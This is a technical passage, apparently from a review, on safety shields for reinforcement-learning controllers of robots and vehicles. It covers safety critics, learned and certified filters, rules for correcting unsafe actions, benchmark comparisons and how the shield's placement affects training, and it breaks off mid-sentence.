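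Finally, the formula assumes that at most one constraint is active. Suppose a second signal is also at 0.5, with sensitivities $(0.5,0)$ and a limit of 0.8. The proposed action breaks both limits. The layer computes a multiplier for each, 1.2 and 0.8, and applies only the larger. It returns $(0.64,-0.52)$ as before, which takes the second signal to 0.82, above its limit. The closest action that satisfies both limits is $(0.6,-0.55)$. A general quadratic-program solver would find it, but with more computation. Dalal and colleagues suggest merging related signals instead, for example by using only the distance to the nearest wall.

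### Critics that estimate the worst future value

Later work mostly replaced the one-step prediction with an estimate of the whole future. Let $c(s)$ now be a constraint value that is at most zero when the state is acceptable. A safety critic is a network that estimates $Q(s,a)$, the highest value $c$ will ever reach if the agent takes action $a$ now and the safest possible actions afterwards. If the true $Q(s,a)$ is zero or less, the action is safe. For the car, if $c$ is minus the gap, its highest future value under full braking is $v^2/16-d$, which is the earlier Hamilton-Jacobi value with its sign reversed.

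The worst value from now on is either the present one or a later one, which gives the backup equation

$$Q(s,a)=\max\left\{c(s),\ \min_{a'}Q(s',a')\right\}.$$

Training uses the recorded next state as $s'$, so it doesn't require a hand-written model of the dynamics. The critic takes the action as an input, so the shield can also compare actions during operation without predicting the states that follow.

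This equation has too many solutions. If $c$ never exceeds 100, a critic that outputs 100 everywhere satisfies it perfectly. Jaime Fisac and colleagues solved the problem in 2019 with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1:

$$Q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,c(s)+\gamma\max\left\{c(s),\ \min_{a'}Q(s',a')\right\}.$$

As the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the discount makes the update a contraction. Each exact update of all the states shrinks the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so the updates converge to a single solution. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) proves this property for a driving critic. A neural network trained on samples performs the updates only approximately, so the convergence proof does not apply to it.

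Discounting also changes the computed value. *λ-Reachability* (2026) notes that the original value is recovered only as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For smaller $\gamma$, the error always makes states look safer than they are, because the update averages the worst future value with the current constraint value, which cannot be higher. For example, if a system is bound to violate the constraint, and its constraint value is $-1$ until the violation and $+1$ from then on, its discounted value $n$ steps before the violation is $2\gamma^n-1$.

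| Discount factor | Doomed states that look unsafe | Warning time at ten steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Up to 6 steps before the violation | 0.6 s |
| 0.99 | Up to 68 steps | 6.8 s |
| 0.999 | Up to 692 steps | 69 s |

The car needs 2.5 seconds to stop from 20 metres per second, so a critic with $\gamma=0.9$ could approve actions long after it was too late to stop. The exact numbers depend on how the engineer scales $c$. A larger penalty after the violation gives an earlier warning.

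*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this distortion by having its critic estimate a reward that the system receives only when it first reaches a known safe base set without having violated the constraint. Discounting lowers the value of late arrivals but doesn't change which states have a positive value. The network must therefore distinguish small positive values from zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, an arrival after 500 steps has a value of only about 0.007.

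A critic can also replace an analytic barrier function. *Safety with Agency*, a project at Princeton, proves that the exact safety value function is a valid discrete-time control barrier function. The project used this result to build a filter and tested it with people in assisted car racing. *Deep QP Safety Filter* (Kim and Kim, 2026) learns a quadratic-program filter for systems with unknown dynamics. Its convergence result covers the exact setting, which excludes the errors of a real network.

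### A learned filter on a humanoid robot

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, used a safety critic for a humanoid with 29 joints. Searching over all joint commands for the safest or closest action would take too long at every step, so they trained two more networks to do it. A backup actor outputs the action with the lowest estimated $Q$, which supplies the minimum in the backup equation. A filter network takes the action $a_0$ proposed by the task policy and outputs a corrected action $a$. Its training minimises

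$$\|a-a_0\|^2+\lambda\max\{0,\ Q(s,a)+\delta\},$$

where $\delta$ is a safety margin. With a large $\lambda$, the filter first satisfies the critic and then stays as close to the proposal as it can.

The same expression still gives an answer when no action passes, for example after a hard push, whereas a hard projection has no solution. A perfect minimiser would then choose an action whose predicted worst value is at most $D^2/\lambda$ above the lowest achievable value, where $D$ is the greatest distance between any two actions.

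In simulation, the robot had to follow a walking command while keeping all 31 links out of protected regions that represented people. A second task added a push at the start. The comparison filter applied an analytic barrier function to a simplified model of the robot's base, with several values of the gain $\kappa$.

| Controller | Safe episodes, walking | Return, walking | Safe episodes, pushed | Return, pushed |
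|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Barrier, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Barrier, gain 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% | 116 |
| Barrier, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

FAITH had two violations in 4,096 walking episodes, a safety rate of 99.95 per cent, and kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered return. At the same safety rate, the barrier filter earned about 8 per cent less. With a gain of 1, the barrier filter earned almost the same return as FAITH but had 12 violations. The learned filter, FAITH, is therefore better here, though the simple hand-designed barrier filter comes close.

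After a push, about one episode in seven still ended in a violation. The learned controller often let the system fall away from the protected region, which explains its low return; falling did not count as unsafe. In the episodes that every controller failed, FAITH had the smallest average intrusion into the region, but the differences were small compared with the variation between episodes.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the controller on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, which recovered from a light push and, after a stronger push, fell away from a row of boxes. They collected no failure statistics on the hardware. They state that the controller has no formal guarantee because of discounting, the finite $\lambda$ and learning errors.

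### Predicting failure over a short horizon

A critic can also be trained to make a narrower prediction, such as whether the robot will fail within the next half second. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained one for a simulated four-legged robot. They label each recorded state as safe if no failure follows within $H$ steps. Labels for later failures get less weight, which is multiplied by 0.95 for each step of delay. The labels depend on the policy that collected the data, so a state can be labelled unsafe even if a better policy would have recovered from it.

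Five critics make each prediction, and the shield uses the average of the most pessimistic ones. It then requires the predicted safety not to fall too quickly. Near the proposed action, this condition is roughly linear, $q^\top a\ge b$, where $q$ is the gradient of the critic with respect to the action. The correction is

$$a^*=a_0+\frac{\max(0,\ b-q^\top a_0)}{\|q\|^2+\sigma^2/\lambda}\,q,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the five predictions. If the critics agree, $\sigma$ is zero and this is the projection of Dalal and colleagues with the signs reversed. If they disagree, the correction shrinks. Ju and colleagues use $\lambda=1000$, so this has little effect when the gradient is large. But with $\|q\|=0.01$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the shield makes only 29 per cent of the required correction. The pessimistic average makes the shield more cautious in unfamiliar states, while the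 extra term weakens its response there. Because the formula is differentiable, the agent can also learn through it during training.

The agents were trained on flat ground, then tested with random pushes, noisy actions and uneven terrain. The shielded agents succeeded more often than an unshielded agent and one with a learned barrier function, and their advantage was largest when disturbances were frequent. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious. Half a second is long enough for a stumbling robot but would be too short for the example car.

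Ju and colleagues also compared a critic that rates states, using the simulator to predict the next state, with one that rates states and actions directly. On uneven ground, the simulator's nominal model sometimes predicted a sharp loss of safety that did not happen, so the shield made needless corrections. The direct critic performed better under pushes and on new terrain but worse with frequent noise in the actions.

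### Certifying the filter after training

A guarantee does not have to come from the training. An engineer can train a critic by any method, freeze it and then try to prove that the finished network is a valid shield. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, reduce the proof to two conditions:

1. Wherever $Q(s,a)\le 0$, the state $s$ satisfies the constraint.
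2. Wherever $Q(s,a)\le 0$, the next state $f(s,a)$ offers at least one action $a'$ with $Q(f(s,a),a')\le 0$.

These conditions restore the induction because an approved action leads to a state that satisfies the constraint and again has an approved action. The conditions concern only the sign of the finished network's output, so if they hold, it does not matter whether the discount or the training distorted the estimates.

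To check the networks, a solver searches all states and actions, rather than a sample, for a counterexample. Because the networks are built from piecewise linear units, this search becomes a mixed-integer optimisation problem. If the solver finds a counterexample, the engineer trains the network further on it and repeats the check.

This training tends to shrink the approved set. With an ordinary network as the critic, none of the four test systems ended with a verified set of any size. Li and colleagues prevented this with a network that processes the state in one branch and the state and action in another, then multiplies the results. Verification reduced the set's size from 0.77 to 0.69 for a unicycle-like vehicle and from 0.66 to 0.50 for a two-joint arm. Verification was necessary because the networks had initially marked part of the forbidden region as safe in all four systems.

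The filter runs without a model, but the proof requires one, the function $f$ in the second condition. Li and colleagues assume that $f$ is exact and free of disturbances. For a real robot, the condition would have to hold for every next state that a conformant model allows. Learning can still be worthwhile when such a model exists, because checking a proposed safe set may be easier than computing one. The examples so far are small, with three to six state and action variables in total, and solving time limits the size of the problems the method can handle.

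Yin and colleagues make the proof easier by restricting what the network can learn. Their filter is a quadratic program, like a predictive safety filter for a linear system, but reinforcement learning chooses the coefficients of its constraints. To certify the filter, they search for the worst case, which is the combination of a state in a flat-sided safe set and a proposed action for which the filter's output would take the system furthest outside the set. In this search, they replace the filter with the optimality conditions of its quadratic program. The problem is hard to solve exactly, so they compute a bound on the worst case. If the bound lies inside the set, the filter is safe for every proposed action; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

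The certificate assumes a known linear model and a solver that reaches the exact optimum. The fast version of the filter stops after about ten iterations, so the proof does not cover it without further work. The proof also does not cover the team's main test, a simulated cart-pole with nonlinear dynamics, where the evidence comes from 100 episodes per setting. With the strongest noise in the stabilisation task, 85 per cent of steps broke a limit without a filter, 9.6 per cent with an ordinary learned network, and none with the learned quadratic program. The learned quadratic program needed about 60,000 arithmetic operations per step, against 2.2 million for a conventional predictive filter.

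That conventional filter failed to find a solution under the strongest noise, but this is weak evidence against predictive filters in general. It also failed on a simple linear system, where its model was exact. With an exact model, a properly designed predictive filter that finds one plan can always find the next, so the team's setup probably caused the failure.

### Where the data run out

The main objection to learned checks is that they are least reliable near accidents, where they matter most. A competent agent rarely comes close to an accident, so its recordings contain few examples of one. A working shield makes this worse by keeping the agent out of the dangerous states whose data would correct the critic. As training continues, recent safe data can also overwrite what the network learned from earlier failures.

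Choosing the best action makes such errors more harmful. Suppose ten actions are all slightly unsafe, with a true value of 0.1, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each action has a 31 per cent chance of looking safe, so there is a 97.5 per cent chance that at least one does. A shield that searches for an acceptable action will find it.

Some methods deliberately collect dangerous experience. Ju and colleagues store unsafe transitions in a separate buffer and draw 80 per cent of each training batch from it. Zhang and colleagues sometimes let the backup actor control the robot, so that the critic is trained on the results of emergency manoeuvres. Without those runs, the safety rate in a simple one-dimensional test fell from 100 to 84 per cent on average and varied widely between seeds. In earlier work, Dalal and colleagues found that varied training data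 can matter more than prediction accuracy. When they repeated one random action throughout each pretraining episode, the predictions became more accurate but the safety layer worked less well. In practice, dangerous experience has to come from a simulator or from hardware that can survive the failures.

Another approach is to make the safety estimate more pessimistic when several critics disagree. Ju and colleagues found that disagreement rose in unfamiliar conditions. They report that their critic classed 8.0 per cent of unsafe episodes as safe on flat ground and 17.6 per cent on uneven terrain, against 16.8 and 24.8 per cent for an earlier fall predictor. The overall accuracy they report, about 60 per cent, is too low to be consistent with these rates, so the rates are more useful as a comparison than as absolute figures. Even with the pessimistic average, the miss rate more than doubled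 on uneven terrain. Disagreement doesn't reveal every error, because critics trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

A shield can also adapt to its prediction errors during operation. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) compare the critic's predictions with what happens and use the errors to adjust a range of possible safety values. The filter switches to a learned safe policy when that range indicates danger. In simulations of a simple car and a standard safety benchmark, this method had fewer violations than a fixed threshold, especially in situations unlike the training data. Huriot et al. call the guarantee soft. The filter has to observe errors before it can adapt to them, so adaptation does little to prevent a collision if one happens on the first error.

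The strongest reply is to make the check stricter where data are scarce, by an amount that a theorem justifies. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) look for a set in which some policy can keep the system for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. They estimate that probability from recorded transitions and subtract a multiple of an uncertainty term $\sigma(s,a)$, so the shield rejects an action until there is enough evidence for it. In the simplest case, where each state-action pair has its own entry, $\sigma=1/\sqrt{n+1}$ after $n$ visits, which is 1 for an untried action and 0.1 after 99 trials.

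A set chosen because it looks safe in one dataset may look safe only by chance. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore build a candidate set from one dataset and certify it with a second, collected independently under a fixed policy. The learning agent must not train on the second dataset, and each later update of the shield needs a new dataset for certification. If the set passes the test, it has the stated property with a chosen level of confidence.

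This removes the need for a full model but requires other assumptions. The engineer must know a finite list of features in which the transition probabilities are linear, and how quickly those features vary with the state. The number of actions must be finite, and the shield needs an initial safe set. The guarantee covers only $N$ steps, so the risk adds up over a longer run, as it does with any per-step threshold.

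The test used a simulated car that must build up momentum to leave a valley, with 30 random seeds for each of two learning algorithms. The shield raised the number of runs without violations from 9 to 30 for each algorithm. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 for one algorithm and fell from 23 to 20 for the other. Thirty runs without a violation are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10 per cent. The formal guarantee does not rule out such failures, because the simulated car moves deterministically through infinitely many positions, and no finite list of features can describe this motion exactly.

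## Choosing how to correct an unsafe action

A safety check only sorts actions into safe and unsafe, so the shield also needs a rule for what to execute when the agent proposes an unsafe one. It can replace the proposal with a known safe action, project it onto the closest safe action, or mask unsafe actions so that the agent never proposes them. If the check is sound and the rule always returns a safe action, all three methods give the same safety guarantee. They differ in how much computation they need, how much they disturb the task, and what the agent learns.

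### Three rules applied to one car

Let $A_s(s)$ be the set of safe actions in state $s$. Action replacement executes the agent's action $a$ if it is safe and a substitute $\psi(s)$ otherwise:

$$a_{\text{exec}}=\begin{cases}a & \text{if } a\in A_s(s)\\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The substitute is either the fallback controller's action or a random draw from the safe actions. Action projection executes the safe action closest to the proposal:

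$$a_{\text{exec}}=\arg\min_{\hat a\in A_s(s)}\|\hat a-a\|.$$

Action masking changes the policy itself. With a finite list of actions, it sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and rescales the rest:

$$\pi_m(a|s)=\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\sum_{b\in A_s(s)}\pi(b|s)}\quad\text{for } a\in A_s(s).$$

If a policy brakes with probability 0.2, holds speed with 0.3 and accelerates with 0.5, and accelerating is unsafe, the masked policy brakes with probability 0.4 and holds speed with 0.6. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues proposed a linear rescaling. It stretches or shrinks the full range $[l,u]$ of each action component to fit the safe range $[l_s,u_s]$:

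$$a_{\text{exec}}=l_s+(a-l)\,\frac{u_s-l_s}{u-l}.$$

The car in the earlier example is 27.2 metres from an obstacle and travelling at 20 metres per second. The exact check allows accelerations from −8 to 0.78 m/s². The agent can choose accelerations from −8 to 2 m/s², and it proposes 2 m/s².

| Rule | Executed if the agent proposes 2 | Executed if it proposes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement by the fallback | −8 | 0 |
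| Random replacement | Anything from −8 to 0.78, on average −3.61 | 0 |
| Projection | 0.78 | 0 |
| Masking by linear rescaling | 0.78 | −0.98 |

Masking turns a harmless proposal to hold speed into gentle braking, because $-8+8\times 8.78/10=-0.98$. To hold its speed, the agent would have to propose 1.11 here but 0 at 30 metres, where every action in its range is safe. It therefore has to learn how the effect of a proposed action changes with distance.

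Krasowski and colleagues state the formula only for ranges with the same centre, but here the centres are −3 and −3.61. The arithmetic still works for a single interval. Requiring the same centre would shrink the safe range to between −6.78 and 0.78, and the agent could no longer brake fully.

The smallest correction now may force a larger one later. If the car executes 0.78, it must brake almost fully at the next step to stay safe. If it brakes fully now, it can safely accelerate at up to 1.1 m/s² at the next step. Replacement can therefore make a car alternate between hard braking and speeding up, while projection keeps it close to the safety boundary. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, a few projected actions in a row often left the agent with very few safe ones.

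### What each rule needs

Replacement by a fallback controller requires the least. The shield checks one action and needs one other action already known to be safe, so the computation doesn't grow with the number of actions. Random replacement also needs a way to sample safe actions.

Projection works only if the optimisation problem has a solution and the solver finds it before the deadline. If the problem is a convex quadratic program, the computing time grows polynomially with the problem's size.

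Masking requires knowing the whole safe set, or at least a large part of it. If the shield can verify only one or two actions per state, the agent has too few actions to compare and cannot learn properly. When the set of actions is finite, the shield checks each one. This is easy for a car with three manoeuvres but much harder for a seven-joint arm with five torque levels per joint, which has 78,125 possible combinations.

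The rules also affect which actions the agent tries. If an untrained policy picks uniformly between −8 and 2, 12.2 per cent of its proposals are unsafe. Projection turns all of these into 0.78, and fallback replacement turns them into −8. Random replacement and masking both spread the executed actions evenly over the safe range.

The last two differ once the policy has learned a preference. If its proposals follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, about 67 per cent are unsafe. Random replacement spreads these across the whole safe range, so the car often brakes hard unnecessarily. Masking produces a narrow distribution around −0.1. Projection moves the unsafe proposals to a single point. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing, and it can remove the signal the agent learns from.

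### The benchmark of 2023

In 2023, Krasowski and colleagues published the first benchmark to cover all three rules. Its two tasks were balancing an inverted pendulum (two state variables and one action) and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane under disturbances (six state variables and two actions). For each task, all the shields used the same control-invariant set.

The team trained five algorithm variants with ten random seeds each. Two were versions of proximal policy optimization (PPO), one with continuous and one with discrete actions. PPO is on-policy, meaning it is designed to train on data from the current policy. The others were deep Q-learning (DQN) and two methods for continuous actions, TD3 and soft actor-critic (SAC). These three are off-policy and can learn from actions that another controller chose.

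A corrected action raises the question of what the agent should record. Suppose the car's agent proposed 2, the shield executed 0.78, and the environment returned a reward for 0.78. The benchmark compared four records, which it calls learning tuples:

- *Naive*: the proposal, 2, with the reward.
- *Adaption penalty*: the proposal, 2, with the reward minus a penalty for needing correction.
- *Safe action*: the executed action, 0.78, with the reward.
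- *Both*: the penalised record and the safe-action record together.

Masking used only the naive record. No shielded agent violated a constraint. Without a shield, the three agents with continuous actions still had violation rates of 94 to 96 per cent on the quadrotor after training. But unshielded PPO with discrete actions had no violations in the final tests and matched the reward of the best shielded version, so a shield does not always improve the trained policy.

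The quadrotor results in the final tests, averaged over the five variants, were as follows. Values closer to zero are better.

| Record | Random replacement | Fallback replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −0.18 | −0.23 | −0.24 |
| Adaption penalty | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.21 |
| Safe action | −0.25 | not tested | −0.27 |
| Both | −0.24 | not tested | −0.24 |

Random replacement had a better average than projection, and a constant penalty improved the results in all three columns. With the naive record, the shield changed about 8 per cent of actions under random replacement and 37 per cent under projection. The penalty reduced these shares to about 6 and 24 per cent.

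Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the algorithm. Masking scored best of all with TD3, at −0.16, but scored −0.43 with continuous PPO, the worst result among the shielded agents that used the naive record. Recording the safe action improved projection for every off-policy algorithm but made it much worse for both versions of PPO, which then learned from actions their own policies had not chosen. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend the penalty where possible and the safe-action record only for off-policy learning. They warn that a penalty can also fail, for instance if the agent learns to avoid corrections and neglects its task.

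On the pendulum, nearly every combination scored between −0.06 and −0.15. The exceptions, the PPO agents that used projection and recorded the safe action, scored −1.14 and −0.52.

These results are weak evidence about cars or robot arms. Both tasks are low-dimensional and reward the agent for staying near the middle of the safe set, so a correction rarely works against the goal. A car's fallback is to stop, which does work against its goal. The mask was also at a disadvantage on the quadrotor, because it could use only a box centred in the action range.

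Krasowski and colleagues cite other comparisons, but these do not establish a clear ranking of the methods. Ceusters and colleagues (2023) found that fallback replacement performed better than random replacement in energy management. Brosowsky and colleagues (2021) found that masking converged slightly faster than projection in adaptive cruise control.

### Masks for more general safe sets

A year after the benchmark, *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) removed the box restriction and described three masks for convex safe sets.

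The ray mask draws a line from the centre $c$ of the safe set through the proposed action. It then shrinks the proposal's distance from the centre in proportion:

$$a_{\text{exec}}=c+\frac{\lambda_s(a)}{\lambda(a)}(a-c),$$

where $\lambda_s(a)$ and $\lambda(a)$ are the distances from $c$ to the edge of the safe set and to the edge of the full action set in that direction. For the car, a proposal of 2 again gives 0.78, and a proposal of 0 gives −0.79. Proposals below −3.61 stay as they are, because the two edges coincide on that side.

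The generator mask requires the safe set to be a zonotope, with center $c$ and generator matrix $G$. The agent chooses the coefficients $\beta$, each between −1 and 1, and the shield executes $c+G\beta$, which lies in the zonotope by definition. The distributional mask sets the policy's probability density to zero outside the safe set and scales up the rest. This preserves the relative likelihood of safe actions, so the mask doesn't change a safe action such as holding speed into braking.

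Stolz and colleagues tested the masks with PPO, using ten seeds per task. The tasks were to reach a goal past an obstacle, stabilise a quadrotor in two or three dimensions, and make a two-legged figure walk within a limit on total motor power, a constraint that concerns power supply rather than safety. The table gives the average return.

| Task | Allowed share of actions | No mask | Random replacement | Ray | Generator | Distributional |
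|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 70% | −71.0 | −60.2 | −20.5 | 18.6 | −13.7 |
| 2D quadrotor | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| 3D quadrotor | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Walker | 8% | 1 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 | too slow to test |

Random replacement did about as well as the masks on the quadrotors but far worse on the other two tasks. At first, more than nine in ten of the walker's proposed actions broke the power limit, so most of its movements were random replacements. Replacement's good average in 2023 may therefore be due more to the use of stabilisation tasks than to the method itself.

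Most of the extra computing time went into finding the safe set. In the obstacle task, training took 0.05 hours without a mask, 0.70 with the generator mask, 0.87 with the ray mask and 0.82 with replacement, which used the same safe set. The distributional mask was much slower because it drew each action with a long random walk. Training the walker took about 60 hours with this mask, compared with 0.35 hours without a mask.

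That mask also sampled actions from the truncated policy but wrongly updated the agent using the original policy's probabilities. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2025) approximates the safe set by a box, for which the truncated probabilities have an exact formula. In the paper's two obstacle tasks, agents trained with the original probabilities failed to learn, while those trained with the corrected ones succeeded. The quadrotor results were mixed, and with PPO one version using the original probabilities did slightly better than the approximations.

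The 2025 method also makes sampling faster. The simplest approach is to draw from the original policy until an action is safe. If the car's policy were centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, this would take about 136 draws on average. For a single interval, a formula avoids these repeated draws. For convex sets in several dimensions, the 2025 method makes at most 100 attempts in the tests before it switches to a random walk. The same work covers safe sets with separate parts, such as swerving left or right but not driving straight on. For other non-convex sets, it recommends limiting the number of attempts and then using a fallback action, which biases the sampling.

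Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, want a correction rule to intervene as little as possible and to preserve the full learning signal, but these aims conflict. Projection leaves safe proposed actions unchanged but maps many unsafe ones to the same safe action. The ray mask keeps different proposed actions distinct, but it also changes safe ones.

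### Small corrections and fallback policies

A minimal correction sounds like the least harmful choice, but a recent manipulation experiment found otherwise. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, simulated an arm that carries metal objects past a charged battery. An object that comes close to both terminals at once can cause a short circuit. A fixed, pretrained policy controlled the arm, and the filter responded to rejected actions in one of four ways:

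- *Holding* cancelled the movement.
- *Retreat* moved the object away from the hazard.
- *Sampled search* tried a list of alternatives, starting with those closest to the proposal.
- *Projection* looked for a nearby action that met a barrier condition.

With the same safety check, holding still had a task completion rate 28 to 30 percentage points lower than retreating and was no safer. Sampled search and projection left substantially more hazard than retreating. Moving away probably helped because the check looked only three steps ahead and assumed that the object would not rotate, so an action that passed could still lead to danger. With a check that guarantees recoverability, small corrections would not carry this added risk, though an arm that holds still could remain stuck.

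Some recent wrappers hand control to a complete fallback policy without checking individual actions. The wrapper in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) switches between a trained policy and a fallback policy that provably reaches a goal region. At each step, it chooses between them using one evaluation of the trained policy's critic and one random number. It needs no model or optimisation, and under the paper's assumptions the combined controller still reaches the goal.

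Malaniya and colleagues state that this wrapper does not detect or prevent constraint violations, so it is not a shield. A car using this wrapper could reach its destination every time and still hit something on the way. For safety, the switch has to depend on a check of the constraint. The Simplex architecture does this by switching to a certified backup controller when a monitor predicts a loss of safety.

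### When projection finds no solution

Projection solvers sometimes return no action, even though a correctly computed safe set always contains one when the state is recoverable. The constraint may require more than the actuators can deliver, several constraints may conflict, or rounding errors may make a solvable problem look unsolvable. In Cao and colleagues' test, projection found no suitable correction in 9.0 per cent of interventions and fell back on holding.

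One linear constraint $q^\top u\ge b$ with separate limits on each input has a solution exactly when the largest achievable value of $q^\top u$ is at least $b$. Setting each input to whichever limit makes $q^\top u$ larger gives that value. The earlier two-second following rule fails this test because it required $-2a\ge 20$ and full braking reaches only 16. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) presents algorithms that solve problems of this kind in predictable time. They also distinguish commands certified as feasible, problems certified as infeasible, and cases that rounding errors leave unresolved. A shield should treat an unresolved case as a failure.

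An engineer can rule out some failures before deployment. For linear systems with one quadratic barrier and no input limits, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) gives an exact condition under which the barrier constraint has a solution throughout the safe set.

Another option is to design the constraint around the fallback. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) simulate every vehicle braking to a standstill along its route and use the smallest safety margin along the way as the barrier. Braking then always satisfies the constraint, so a solution exists at every step. Because the problem is nonconvex, the filter solves quadratic programs and checks the result exactly before using it. The guarantee assumes an exact vehicle model and cooperative vehicles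 that share their states and routes without delay.

If projection fails anyway, the filter can switch to a backup controller, as *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proposes. The switch is safe only if the backup is valid in the current state. *FastBridge* (2026) requires its backup policy to respect the input limits, vary smoothly with the state and bring the system into a terminal set where it can stay.

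The last resort is to relax the constraint. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* keeps the input limits fixed but lets the solver violate the barrier condition with a penalty, so that a solution always exists. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (2025) similarly minimises violations, because its many constraints often conflict. This limits the harm, but the constraints are no longer guaranteed to hold.

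### A decision procedure

1. Build and verify a fallback controller first. Every rule may need it, if only when a computation runs late.
2. If the agent chooses from a short list and the shield can check every entry in time, mask the unsafe ones.
3. If the shield can check only individual continuous actions, use replacement. If the fallback interrupts the task too often, test a few actions between the proposal and the fallback. For the car, halving the interval gives −3, −0.5 and 0.75, which all pass. Three checks thus come within 0.04 m/s² of the projected action, and the fallback remains available if none passes.
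4. If a valid barrier function or predictive filter already exists, or sudden corrections would themselves cause harm, use projection. Aim slightly inside the safe set to leave room for numerical error and for the next decision.
5. If the whole safe set is available as a convex set and the agent has yet to be trained, compare a generator or ray mask with replacement on the actual task. Don't add either mask to a finished policy without retraining, because it would change actions that were already safe.
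6. During training, start with the proposed action and a small penalty for corrections. Record the executed action only with an off-policy algorithm.
7. If projection finds no solution before the deadline, execute the next step of the last verified plan, or the fallback controller if it is valid in the current state. If neither is available, minimise the violation within the actuator limits and record that the system has left its guarantee. If a test certifies that no solution exists in a state the shield had classed as recoverable, stop using the shield until someone has corrected the barrier or the model's bounds.

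## Training an agent with the shield in place

The correction rule determines which action the system executes. An engineer separately chooses whether to hide the correction from the learning algorithm or build it into the policy. The system is equally safe either way, but the choice can determine whether the agent learns its task.

### Shield in the environment or in the policy

Most learning algorithms for continuous actions train two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return that follows an action. This critic predicts reward, unlike the safety critics described earlier. Training shifts the actor's proposed actions in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate.

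If the shield is part of the environment, the algorithm treats the shield and the machine as one unknown system. It proposes an action $u$ and receives the next state and the reward. The critic learns the value of proposed actions, including unsafe ones, and the algorithm needs no changes.

If the shield is part of the policy, the projection becomes the actor's last layer, and the critic learns only the value of executed actions. To improve the actor, the algorithm must also calculate how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed action, which is possible because a projection usually has a derivative.

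Let $\Phi(x,u)$ be the safe action executed in state $x$, and let $\theta$ be the actor's weights. A deterministic policy always proposes the same action in the same state. For such a policy, the directions of improvement, averaged over the visited states, are

$$\text{environment: }\ \nabla_\theta\pi(x)\,\nabla_u q(x,u),\qquad \text{policy: }\ \nabla_\theta\pi(x)\,\nabla_u\Phi(x,u)\,\nabla_{\Phi}\,q(x,\Phi(x,u)).$$

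Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the shield is treated as part of the environment or as part of the agent. In both designs, the actor proposes an action based on the state, the shield projects it to a safe action, and the safe action leads to the next state and reward. Projection leaves safe actions unchanged, so an actor in the shielded environment can reproduce any safe policy by proposing that policy's actions. The proof assumes a convex safe set, in which every proposal has exactly one closest safe action.

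For some algorithms, even the individual updates are the same wherever the shield sits. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) samples its actions from a learned distribution and scores them by how much better the results were than expected, using terms of the form $r+\gamma v(x')-v(x)$. The value $v$ depends only on the state, so moving the shield doesn't change these terms. Two training runs with the shield in different places therefore produce the same policy if they start with the same weights and use the same random numbers. The analysis doesn't cover PPO and soft actor-critic, which modify the basic update.

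TD3 uses a deterministic policy and a critic that takes the action as an input. With TD3, the two designs can produce different policies because action aliasing affects them differently.

### The geometry of action aliasing

Actions with two components, such as steering and acceleration, can be drawn as points on a plane. If the safe actions form a convex region, projection moves all unsafe points on a line running perpendicularly outward from an edge to the same point on that edge, however far out they start. At a corner, it moves a wedge of unsafe points to the corner. All proposals projected to the same point lead to the same next state and reward, so the data don't show that one was closer to being safe than another.

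Suppose the edge comes from the constraint $0.6a_1+0.8a_2\le 1$. The shield maps the proposals $(0.9,\,1.2)$ and $(1.2,\,1.6)$ to the same action, $(0.6,\,0.8)$. With the shield in the environment, an exact critic gives both proposals the same value, so the critic's value is flat perpendicular to the edge. If the best action lies inside the region, the actor gets no signal to move its proposals inward.

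With the shield in the policy, the critic has a useful slope at the executed action, but part of that slope is lost on the way back through the projection. The projection's Jacobian, its matrix of derivatives, is

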